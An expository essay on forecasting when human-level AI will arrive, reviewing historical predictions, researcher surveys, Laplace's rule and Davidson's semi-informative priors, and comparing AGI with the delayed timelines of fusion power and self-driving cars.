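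The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column that the paper had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others were on both sides of the comparison, because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then compared the groups again by occupation:

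| Group | Predicted human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted it more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small but differ a good deal, and people who had made AGI their career were the most optimistic. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI roughly twenty years away.

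Even that cluster is weak evidence that people habitually predict human-level AI a constant number of years ahead. AI Impacts (2015) edited the same database and recorded the earliest year by which each person had implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. The dates of the predictions were almost uncorrelated with how far ahead they looked (0.13), which is consistent with people continually postponing the expected date. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, too short a period to distinguish this pattern clearly from predictions of a fixed date.

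The six earliest predictions stand out because all six gave a shorter wait than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. AI researchers writing before 2000 gave a median date of 1988, though there were only seven of them and most wrote very early. Those writing later gave a median of 2051. As a group, AI researchers became more cautious after the first failures.

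The database also has fewer independent forecasts than entries. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 individual forecasts in the edited version and found that about 70% came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The institute that commissioned the search had ties to the futurists' circle, and Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with other contacts would have found different forecasts.

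### What surveys of researchers found

Unlike most published predictions, surveys include people who would not have volunteered a date. AI Impacts compared the two and found that median dates from surveys were roughly a decade later than those from public statements by similar people. The questions about human-level AI were worded differently in the surveys below, so only the last three are directly comparable.

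| Year | Respondents | When they expected human-level AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, 42% later |
| 2006 | Attendees of a conference for Dartmouth's fiftieth anniversary | 41% in more than 50 years, 41% never |
| 2011 | 35 attendees of a conference on machine intelligence | Median 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups, including highly cited AI authors | Median 2040 |
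| 2016 | 352 authors at leading AI conferences | 50% chance by 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 authors | 50% chance by 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors | 50% chance by 2047 |

The organisers of the 2006 conference used the Dartmouth conjecture's wording to ask when machines would simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning. In 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom used a lower threshold, a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the last three surveys, which asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This stricter threshold may explain why the predicted date in 2016 was twenty years later than in 2012–13.

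Researchers' predicted date for human-level AI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait fell from about 45 years to 38. The date then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers don't seem to be placing human-level AI a fixed distance away, which would push the date back a year with every year that passed. The title of a newer survey report, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends with "sooner than we thought".

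The survey dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance gave a date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied one 34 years away. When the same survey asked about automating every occupation, the median was 2116, 69 years later than when it asked about automating every task. Such a large gap between nearly identical questions suggests that many researchers had no settled date in mind. The 2022 and 2023 questions had the same wording, so a forecaster can put more trust in the change between those surveys than in any one median.

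### Were the optimists typical?

The predictions of a computer chess champion by 1967 and of Good's machine by 1978 or 1994 were wrong. But Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications on AI gave no indication of how fast their authors expected progress. Optimists may have had the most reason to write about their expectations.

Some eminent contemporaries publicly disagreed with the optimists. At a panel in 1961, Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, argued that tasks like pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer that would be very hard to invent. Two years later he thought machines might outsmart people only in the distant future, if ever. John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who admitted he was no computer expert, responded to McCarthy's and Minsky's hopes at the 1961 panel by asking "how long do we have to wait?" In 1965 the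 philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a RAND report criticising the AI methods of the time. Muehlhauser, who had expected the report to be poor, judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

The 1972 poll is the best measure of ordinary opinion among researchers. About three quarters of respondents expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years, so the famous early dates were a minority view. But about 59% expected it within fifty years, or by 2022, and they were also wrong. Researchers as a whole were too optimistic, though by much less than Simon or Good.

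The record would also look bad whether the forecasters were good or bad. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction whose date has passed has failed, and the rest remain open. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field, since nobody can check whose probabilities were sound. The 42% who in 1972 said "more than fifty years" have been right so far, but lists of failed predictions leave them out.

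### Do today's predictions resemble the old ones?

Good called his date a guess. Simon and Minsky, impressed by programs that proved theorems and played games, reasoned from those successes to general intelligence. None of them derived a date from a measured trend. In the three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, the roboticist Hans Moravec, who made two of them, and the AI scientist David Waltz extended the growth of computing power to the point where a machine would match their estimates of the human brain's computing power.

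To explain how this method can fail, Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Computing power grows by grind, and extrapolating its growth was sound. But that growth gives a date for human-level AI only if a fast enough computer is all that was missing, and many predictors never argued that it was. Measured trends are not new in AI forecasting, and a forecaster who relies on one still has to show that the measured quantity leads to AGI.

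The newest forecasts use measurements more closely related to what they predict. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Moravec had to assume that computing power would turn into intelligence, whereas METR was estimating how much AI systems already contribute to AI research. However, METR's estimate covers only one company, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Predicting from a doubled pace that AI will replace all human researchers also still requires judgment.

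A sceptic can reply that every generation thought its evidence was different. The programs of the 1960s did prove theorems, and R1 did save money. A 1982 article in *Fortune* warned of the "first-step fallacy" of taking a simple program that works as a sign that a useful thinking machine will follow. The inventor Danny Hillis recalled that the AI laboratory at MIT was growing explosively when he was a freshman in 1974, and that a few years later he found its methods did not work on larger problems. People inside a boom are badly placed to judge whether it will stall, and today's researchers prove little by pointing to better evidence than Minsky had.

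This reply is strong against anyone who argues only that progress is impressive. It is weaker against the claim that the evidence can be checked, because earlier evidence could also be checked and often failed. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the founders after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent with optimists. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, although he concedes that hindsight makes this hard to know. If he is right, careful readers in the 1960s could have seen that the case for a near date was poor by examining the arguments, which is inside-view work, rather than by consulting any earlier record of failure.

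Most of the recent forecasts that Todd scored also erred the other way, by expecting too little progress. For example, AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Forecasters could underestimate short-run progress and still predict AGI too early, if the last steps prove much harder than the ones before. But these errors count against the assumption that today's forecasters have inherited the founders' bias.

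### How much a false alarm should count

Suppose that both premises hold, and that today's predictions are exactly as unreliable as the old ones. Bayes' rule shows how far a forecaster should discount them. Let *H* be the claim that human-level AI will arrive within twenty years, and *A* the alarm, meaning that prominent researchers publicly predict it will. Then

P(H | A) = P(A | H) P(H) / [P(A | H) P(H) + P(A | not H) P(not H)]

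The term P(A | not H) in the denominator is the false-alarm rate, which can be roughly estimated from history. Human-level AI did not arrive within twenty years of any year from 1956 to 2005. Muehlhauser dates the peak of the early predictions to 1956–1973, which covers 18 of those 50 years, a false-alarm rate of 36%. The other two inputs are assumptions. The forecaster's prior, the probability before hearing any predictions, is assumed to be 10%, and the chance that prominent researchers would predict human-level AI if it were within twenty years is assumed to be 90%.

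A forecaster who starts at 10% expects human-level AI to arrive within twenty years in 100 of 1,000 moments like the present. The alarm would sound in 90 of those 100 and in 324 of the other 900. So 90 of the 414 alarms would be correct, and after hearing one the forecaster should move from 10% to about 22%.

The false-alarm rate depends on whose predictions count. Including every year from 1993 on, when the futurists were publishing, raises the rate to 62% and lowers the forecaster's probability to 14%. Counting all those years is generous, because the early futurists' median date was 2031, more than twenty years ahead. Broad surveys have produced fewer alarms than famous individuals. Neither the 1972 poll nor the 2006 poll found that most respondents expected human-level AI within twenty years. Two polls can't establish a false-alarm rate for surveys, but if it were 15%, a survey in which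 most respondents did expect it would raise the forecaster's probability to 40%.

If someone were always predicting human-level AI, whether or not it was near, the predictions would carry no information, and a forecaster who started at 10% would stay there. The probability would fall below 10% only if researchers were less likely to predict human-level AI when it was close than when it was far away, which is hard to believe. Past false alarms are therefore a reason to give today's predictions less weight, but they are not evidence that AGI is far off. The XPT teams who cited them could reasonably have ignored Kurzweil's date, but they still needed a prior from somewhere else, perhaps from the number of years that had passed without success.

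## Counting years of unsuccessful research

Forecasters can base that prior on the years AI researchers have spent without building AGI. They treat each year as a trial that might have produced AGI, count the failures, and estimate the chance of success in the years ahead. Most people date the field from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gives 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 70 by the end of 2026. Some members of Samotsvety gave weight to such calculations.

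### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematics comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. These assumptions avoid the extreme estimates that come from dividing successes by trials. That division would make the next sunrise certain after only three, and would put the chance of AGI at zero in every future year because no past year has produced it.

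Call the unknown yearly chance of AGI *q*. For any given *q*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. Averaging this over every value of *q* from 0 to 1 gives

∫₀¹ (1 − q)^n dq = 1/(n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next *m* years fail too, given that *n* years already have. That is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is

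P = m/(n + m + 1)

With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/81, or about 20%. With 70 failures by 2026, it is 10/81, or about 12%. Most of the drop comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. The chance for a single year has barely changed, from 1 in 66 for 2021 to 1 in 72 for 2027. After *n* failures, the rule gives even odds of success within another *n* + 1 years, which for AGI means by 2097. People often summarize this by saying that whatever has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again.

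In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil call the rule an invaluable tool for forecasters, who use it to estimate base rates. It requires only a count, so it works even for an event that has never happened.

### A lower chance in the first year

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 Open Philanthropy report, is the fullest treatment of the method. It defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Davidson starts from Laplace's rule but rejects it because, applied in 1956 with no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Anyone familiar with ambitious research projects should have found those probabilities too high. This initial optimism keeps the forecast too optimistic even after 64 years without success.

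Davidson's later essay, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, illustrates the problem by applying the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003. The rule would have given the tower a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year and, after it had stood for 19 years, a 1 in 21 chance of collapsing in the next. But people have better reasons than the tower's age to expect it to stand. Davidson accepts the rule where survival so far is the main evidence, and suggests the future of Christianity as a possible example.

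Laplace's rule also gives different answers for different units of time. The chance of AGI in the first ten years of research is 91% counting in years, 99% counting in months and 83% counting in two-year periods. The unit hardly matters to a forecast made now, after 70 years of failure. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 12.3% counting in years and 12.5% counting in months.

Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first trial, *p*, and let failures lower it from there. After *n* failures, the chance in the next trial is

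1/(n + 1/p)

Laplace's rule is the special case where *p* is one half. One way to read the formula is as a share of successes among real and imagined observations. Laplace in effect adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the record. With *p* = 1/300, Davidson adds one imagined success and 299 imagined failures, so after 70 real failures the chance in the next year is 1 in 370. Over several years it becomes

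P = m/(n + m + 1/p − 1)

which for the ten years to 2036 is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

Using more imagined successes makes the estimate fall more slowly. If the chance starts at 1 in 100, fifty years of failure lower it to 1 in 150 with one imagined success, 1 in 600 with a tenth of a success, and 1 in 105 with ten. Davidson thought the fall to 1 in 600 was too large, because fifty failures are not very surprising when the chance is 1 in 100. He thought the fall to 1 in 105 was too small, and preferred between half an imagined success and one. Within that range, the choice changes the forecast for 2036 by less than a percentage point when the starting chance *p* is 1/300 or lower.

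The choice of *p* matters much more, as the table shows. It uses a 1956 start and one imagined success.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first 50 years | By 2036, forecast at the end of 2020 | By 2036, forecast at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 51% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 4.8% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

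Seventy years of failure rule out great confidence that AGI was easy, but they change the forecast little when *p* is small. They move a forecaster from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, and barely move one who started at 1 in 1,000. A sceptic therefore can't conclude that AGI must be far off just because people have tried for seventy years. To get a forecast of 1% from this method, the sceptic would need to have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years.

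### Past cases behind the first-year chance

Davidson chose *p* by looking at past cases other than AI research. He used four reference classes and called the arguments from all of them fairly weak.

Davidson thought the most relevant reference class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 examples of major advances, which had taken a median of 75 years. Copying their record would be a mistake because the list leaves out fields that failed. An optimistic reading gives a 50% chance of success within 50 years, which makes *p*, the chance of success in the first year of research, 1/50. His conservative reading gives a 25% chance within 100 years, which makes *p* about 1/300. He thought it would be hard to defend a value below 1/3000, which implies only about a 3% chance after a century of sustained work.

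Another reference class sets an upper limit on *p*. Davidson supposed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten technologies that would transform society, and he put the expected number to arrive within ten years below 0.5. The method would predict too many transformative inventions if every such project had a high chance of success, so he concluded that *p* should be below 1/100 for each project's first year, or below 1/300 on a stricter expectation. The principle is sound, but he put little trust in the numbers.

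History gives a similar limit. If only two past developments have changed work and society as much as AGI would, such developments are rare, and AGI must be less likely to arrive in any given year than a development of that size in general. Davidson made the yearly chance proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives modern years more weight than ancient ones, and arrived at an upper bound of 1/130. This reference class is small, with at most two cases and possibly none of comparable size.

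The best data came from mathematics. AI Impacts had found that an unsolved notable conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson ranked this class last because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. Kahneman and Tversky described this trade-off between plentiful data and close resemblance.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He had no formula for combining the classes. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains the report in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which notes that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions.

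### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial.

The first is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done. He counts percentages because he is uncertain by several orders of magnitude about how much work AGI needs, and because in a standard economic model of research, each 1% of extra work raises the level of technology by a constant percentage. To set the chance per trial, he assumed that if AI research had grown at the rate of an ordinary field, the forecast should match the one from calendar years. For the ordinary rate, he used the growth in the number of researchers in the United States, which was about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year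 of AI research contained about two and a half times as many trials as an ordinary year. That roughly doubles the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4% to 8%.

The increase is less than two and a half times because faster growth also raises the number of past failures. If AI research always contains *k* ordinary years' worth of trials per calendar year, the ten-year chance from the end of 2026 is 10k/(80k + 299). This is about 5% when *k* is 2.5, and it stays below 12.5% however large *k* becomes. Steady growth alone therefore cannot raise the forecast above roughly the figure from Laplace's rule. A higher forecast requires growth to speed up or the count to begin later.

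Davidson's other definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power that anyone has used to develop one AI system. He started with the amount of computing a dollar would buy in 1956 and ended with GPT-3, whose training took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and cost about $4.6 million. To compare computing with research, he used an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Better algorithms had cut the computing needed for the same result 44-fold in seven years, or between five and six halvings, while the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled. So he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing. By that measure, a tenfold increase in computing counts for as much as eleven years of ordinary research. He expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and estimated the chance of AGI by then at 7% if the largest training run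 cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

He also tried scales taken from biology. A human brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^21 in two weeks and 10^24 in thirty years. A colleague estimated 10^41 for all the nervous systems in the evolution of humans. One version assumes that AGI was impossible before training runs reached 10^21 operations, since developers would need to run a brain-sized system for a couple of weeks to debug it, and that it has a 50% chance of arriving by 10^41. That range spans 20 tenfold steps, so after *n* steps without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the next *m* is m/(20 + n + m). GPT-3 was only about 2.5 steps past the start, so there were few failures to lower the estimate. This version gave a 13% to 22% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on spending.

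Another version assumes AGI is very likely by 10^41 operations and spreads the probability evenly over the steps. Each failure then raises the chance of success at the next step, because fewer steps remain. This version gave 22% on average. Failures can therefore raise or lower the forecast, depending on whether the forecaster believes there is an amount of computation by which AGI is very likely.

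The table gives Davidson's forecasts for AGI by 2036. They use data up to 2020 and allow for other start dates and faster updating.

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing in the largest training run | 2% | 13% | 22% |

These inputs are now six years old. Davidson cautiously assumed that the largest run in 2036 would cost $100 million, but in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. Suppose that the largest run by the end of 2026 used a thousand times as much computing as GPT-3, and that the next ten years bring another thousandfold increase. Counting computing at Davidson's exchange rate then gives about a 6% chance of AGI by 2036, and the version that runs from 10^21 to 10^41 operations gives about 10.5%.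 Counting calendar years gives 2.6%, and counting researcher-years gives about 5% if research keeps growing at 11%. Accounting for the growth of inputs raises the forecast two- to fourfold over calendar years, much as it did in 2021, but every figure is lower because six more years of research have not produced AGI and less time remains until 2036.

### The overall forecast and its weights

Davidson gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each rule had predicted the absence of AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to *p* = 1/100 and *p* = 1/1000. The chance of 64 failures is 61% with the higher value and 94% with the lower one, so by 2020 the weights should be 39% and 61%. The forecast for 2036 is then 4.4%, compared with 5.2% if the weights stayed fixed. Without this adjustment,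 the forecaster's probabilities for different periods contradict one another.

The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, the forecast that one XPT team cited. Cautious assumptions throughout gave 1% by 2036, and bold ones gave 18%. The 8% estimate fell to 4.6% when Davidson assumed that AGI had not arrived by 2025. He acknowledged that he chose the weights by intuition, and he published a tool so that readers could enter their own.

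### When to start counting

The start date is easy to dispute. The first digital computer dates from 1945, eleven years before the Dartmouth workshop, and philosophers were trying to turn reasoning into symbols by about 1650. One could also argue that the early decades hardly count, because a billion dollars could not buy a machine with computing power comparable to the brain until around 2000.

With Laplace's rule, the forecast depends heavily on the start year. At the end of 2020, counting from 2000 would have given a 43% chance of AGI by 2036, against 20% counting from 1956. At the end of 2026, counting from 2000 still gives 27%. With *p* = 1/300, the same change of start year moves Davidson's 2020 forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because the failures had little effect on it. With *p* = 1/100, it moves from 8.9% to 12%. A late start matters most to someone who thought AGI would be fairly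 easy, because it leaves out failures that should have changed their mind.

Starting the count much earlier seems to lower the estimate further. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, thousands of years of failure bring the chance by 2036 down to about 0.2%. But that counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year in the 2010s. Davidson instead weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduced the seven thousand years before Dartmouth to between 139 and 220 trials. With *p* = 1/300, the chance by 2036 was then about 3%. In a later essay, he recommends averaging the results from several plausible start dates when none stands out. A forecaster can also give less weight to dates that make the failures so far more surprising.

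The method need not give a respectable chance to everything people have long wanted, such as turning lead into gold. Alchemy started much earlier than AGI research, has few people working on it today and is far more likely to be impossible, since the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist.

### One draw or many steps

Laplace's rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, like draws from an urn. But research builds on earlier work, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957 by luck. A commenter on Davidson's essay objected that technology improves over time, presumably making AGI more likely. Another commenter, responding to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong, said that a "first trial" of AGI has no sensible probability and called the approach useless.

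Davidson agreed that the assumption is unrealistic and tested how much it matters. He supposed that AGI needs several independent achievements, each of unknown difficulty, and kept the chance of finishing them all within a century at 25%. The yearly chance then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly falls. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from the early years to later ones. When the achievements had to come in a fixed order, the yearly chance after about fifty years was still within a factor of two of the simple version. He suspected that any other reasonable model would also stay within that factor.

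The models with many parts give similar answers only because the forecaster knows nothing about how many parts are done. Suppose three independent parts are known to be missing, and people have worked on each since 1956. Even with Laplace's generous odds for each part, the chance at the end of 2020 of finishing all three by 2036 was 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. If only one part was missing, the chance was 20%. The number of missing parts therefore matters more than anything in the count of years, and a forecaster has to estimate it by looking at what AI systems can and cannot do.

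### What the count leaves out

Davidson left that evidence out on purpose. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the size of the research effort and on whether AGI existed. That person would not know that computers play chess or write software. The method also does not distinguish well between definitions of AGI, since few people could say how *p* should differ between a machine that matches most professionals and one that beats the best of them.

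Counting failed years leaves out how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his forecasts for the next few years too high, because the systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. By 2026 it probably makes them too low, because a count of 70 failed years does not include the evidence Lifland and colleagues rely on, that AI may already be speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Davidson wrote that the method stops being useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip.

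He meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to update. An alarm of the kind discussed earlier was two and a half times as likely if human-level AI was within twenty years as if it was not. With *p* = 1/300, the chance of AGI within twenty years of 2026 is about 5%, and the alarm raises it to 12%. Under Laplace's rule, the alarm raises the chance from 22% to 41%. Reaching even odds of AGI by 2036 takes much stronger evidence. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's 2.6% needs observations that are 37 times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is not, and one who starts from Laplace's 12% needs observations that are about seven times as likely. A forecaster who has already raised the prior for growth in computing power would be double-counting if they also treated that growth as evidence of progress.

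## Promised technologies that came late: fusion power and self-driving cars

Counting failed years gives every year without AGI the same weight, whether or not anyone had promised AGI for that year. Some sceptics pay more attention to the promises, and compare AGI to technologies that had serious funding and confident dates from people who knew the field, but missed those dates, in the worst cases by decades. Fusion power is the standard example, and self-driving cars joined the list in the late 2010s. If AGI belongs in this class, forecasters should add a long delay to the dates AI companies give.

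### Seventy years of fusion dates

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen, and releases energy. It powers the sun and the hydrogen bomb, and physicists have been trying to use it to generate electricity since the 1950s.

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted useful electricity from fusion by 1975. Time (1955) reported that some scientists thought this highly optimistic, but that Bhabha called it conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, described fusion as a long-range project. As in early AI research, the date people remember came from an optimist whose colleagues disagreed. In 1968 the researcher David Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years later, according to an old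 article excerpted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* (2018).

*Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) looks back on 60 years of briefings. When the research programmes were 10 years old, a reactor was forecast to be 10 years away. At 20 years the forecast was 20 years, and at 30 it was 30. These forecasts almost exactly match Laplace's rule. After ten years without a reactor, the rule gives a 15% chance that there will still be none sixty years later, so fusion's delay is long but not extraordinary.

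In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) fitted curves to 45 published statements about how long fusion would take to arrive. They estimated the wait at 19.3 years in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. Those waits imply arrival in 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041, so the expected date slipped by 29 years between 1993 and 2013 and then stayed the same through 2023. The evidence is weak, because their search was not systematic and they counted jokes such as "fusion is always 50 years away" as forecasts of 50 years.

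### Dates that depended on budgets

The most careful early dates for fusion power were conditional. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) describes five levels of effort. A demonstration reactor might run around 1990 with maximum effort, in the early to mid-1990s with an accelerated programme, in 1998 with an aggressive one, and in the early 21st century with a moderately growing one. If the government only kept research going at an arbitrary level, a practical reactor "might never be built". The plan estimates the total cost from 1978 at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars and notes that others would decide the funding.

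*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) reports that Congress passed a law in 1980 calling for a 20-year, $20 billion fusion effort, but no administration carried it out. Budgets fell during the 1980s and 1990s. Around 1990 an advisory panel set a new target of 2025, assuming that the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, but the 1996 budget was $244 million. Congress then ordered the closure of the country's largest fusion machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), and the United States never built the larger machines that were supposed to follow it.

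The planners predicted fusion by 1998 only if they received the necessary money, which did not come. Lists of failed predictions that include "fusion by 1998" leave out that condition. But lack of money can't explain the whole delay. Dean, who chaired the committee that planned the 1976 programme, had a reason to blame the budgets. The US government's auditor, the GAO, reported in 1979, before the cuts, that predictions of breakeven had already proved overly optimistic. Breakeven is the point at which fusion releases as much energy as the operators put in to start it. A forecaster in 1976 also had to guess which of five budgets Congress would choose, and the predicted date ranged from 1990 to never depending on the budget.

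### A measured trend that flattened

Fusion researchers had an excellent trend to follow, but their experience suggests that a measured trend does not settle when a technology will arrive. Fusion fuel has to be dense and hot, and it has to hold its heat long enough for the reactions to release as much energy as the heating used. Researchers can compare machines by a single number, the triple product, which is the fuel's density multiplied by its temperature and the time for which it keeps its energy.

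*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles the published results. The table gives some of its figures for tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the fuel in place with magnets. ITER is an international tokamak under construction in France.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (10^18 keV s/m³) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | T-3 | 0.02 |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2 |
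| 1984 | Alcator C | 120 |
| 1991 | JET | 610 |
| 1995 | TFTR | 790 |
| 2023 | JET | 140 |
| 2039 (planned) | ITER | 7,400 |

From 1969 to 1984 the fusion triple product doubled about every 14 months, faster than the number of transistors on a chip, and from 1984 to 1995 it doubled about every four years. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 record since. A forecaster who extended the early curve from 1984 would have expected tokamaks to reach ITER's level in 1991, and one who extended the whole curve from 1995 would have expected this around 2000.

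Progress slowed partly because each improvement needed a bigger and more expensive machine. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, found the same pattern across several approaches to fusion, with rapid gains early on and slower ones close to breakeven. They note that people commonly blame the cost of the machines, which exceeds $25 billion for ITER. The flat stretch is also partly due to JET's teams testing longer pulses in 2021 and 2023 rather than trying for a record.

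The triple product was also an imperfect measure of progress towards fusion power. TFTR set its record at exceptionally high temperatures, but extra heat can't make up for low density or a short confinement time. In 1997 JET achieved a higher ratio of energy out to energy in than TFTR without setting a triple-product record. As Wurzel and Hsu point out, a commercial reactor also needs materials that survive the radiation, a way to make its own tritium fuel, a licence and a competitive price, and the triple product doesn't measure any of these.

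A high enough triple product is physically necessary for a fusion reactor, so the measure is more closely tied to a working reactor than most AI benchmarks are to AGI. Extrapolating it still failed because forecasters had to assume that somebody would keep paying for the next machine.

### Ignition and today's dates

Fusion reached one long-promised milestone, ignition, about twelve years late. Dean reported in 2004 that the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which compresses fuel pellets with lasers, was aiming for ignition around 2010. It succeeded on 5 December 2022, when it got 1.5 times as much energy out of a pellet as the lasers delivered to it, and by April 2025 the ratio had reached 4.13. This ratio leaves out most of the electricity the lasers consume, and Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power would need a ratio of about 100 with lasers or 20 with magnets.

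Dates for the next fusion machines are still slipping. In 2021, Wurzel and Hsu listed 2025 for SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, and 2035 for ITER. In 2025 they listed 2027 and 2039, respectively. In August 2026 the company's chief executive said SPARC was "about 80% complete" (Trabish 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*).

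Helion, another American company, has the boldest date, with plans to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Neuhauser (2026) found in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company was hedging on that timeline by September 2026. If Helion delivers in 2028, Bhabha's prediction will have come true 53 years late.

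### Self-driving cars

In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing fleets by 2021, and John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides by that year. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

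All of these dates passed. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after California suspended Cruise's driverless permits because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. By the early 2020s an AGI sceptic could cite self-driving cars as a technology that had seemed nearly finished and then stalled.

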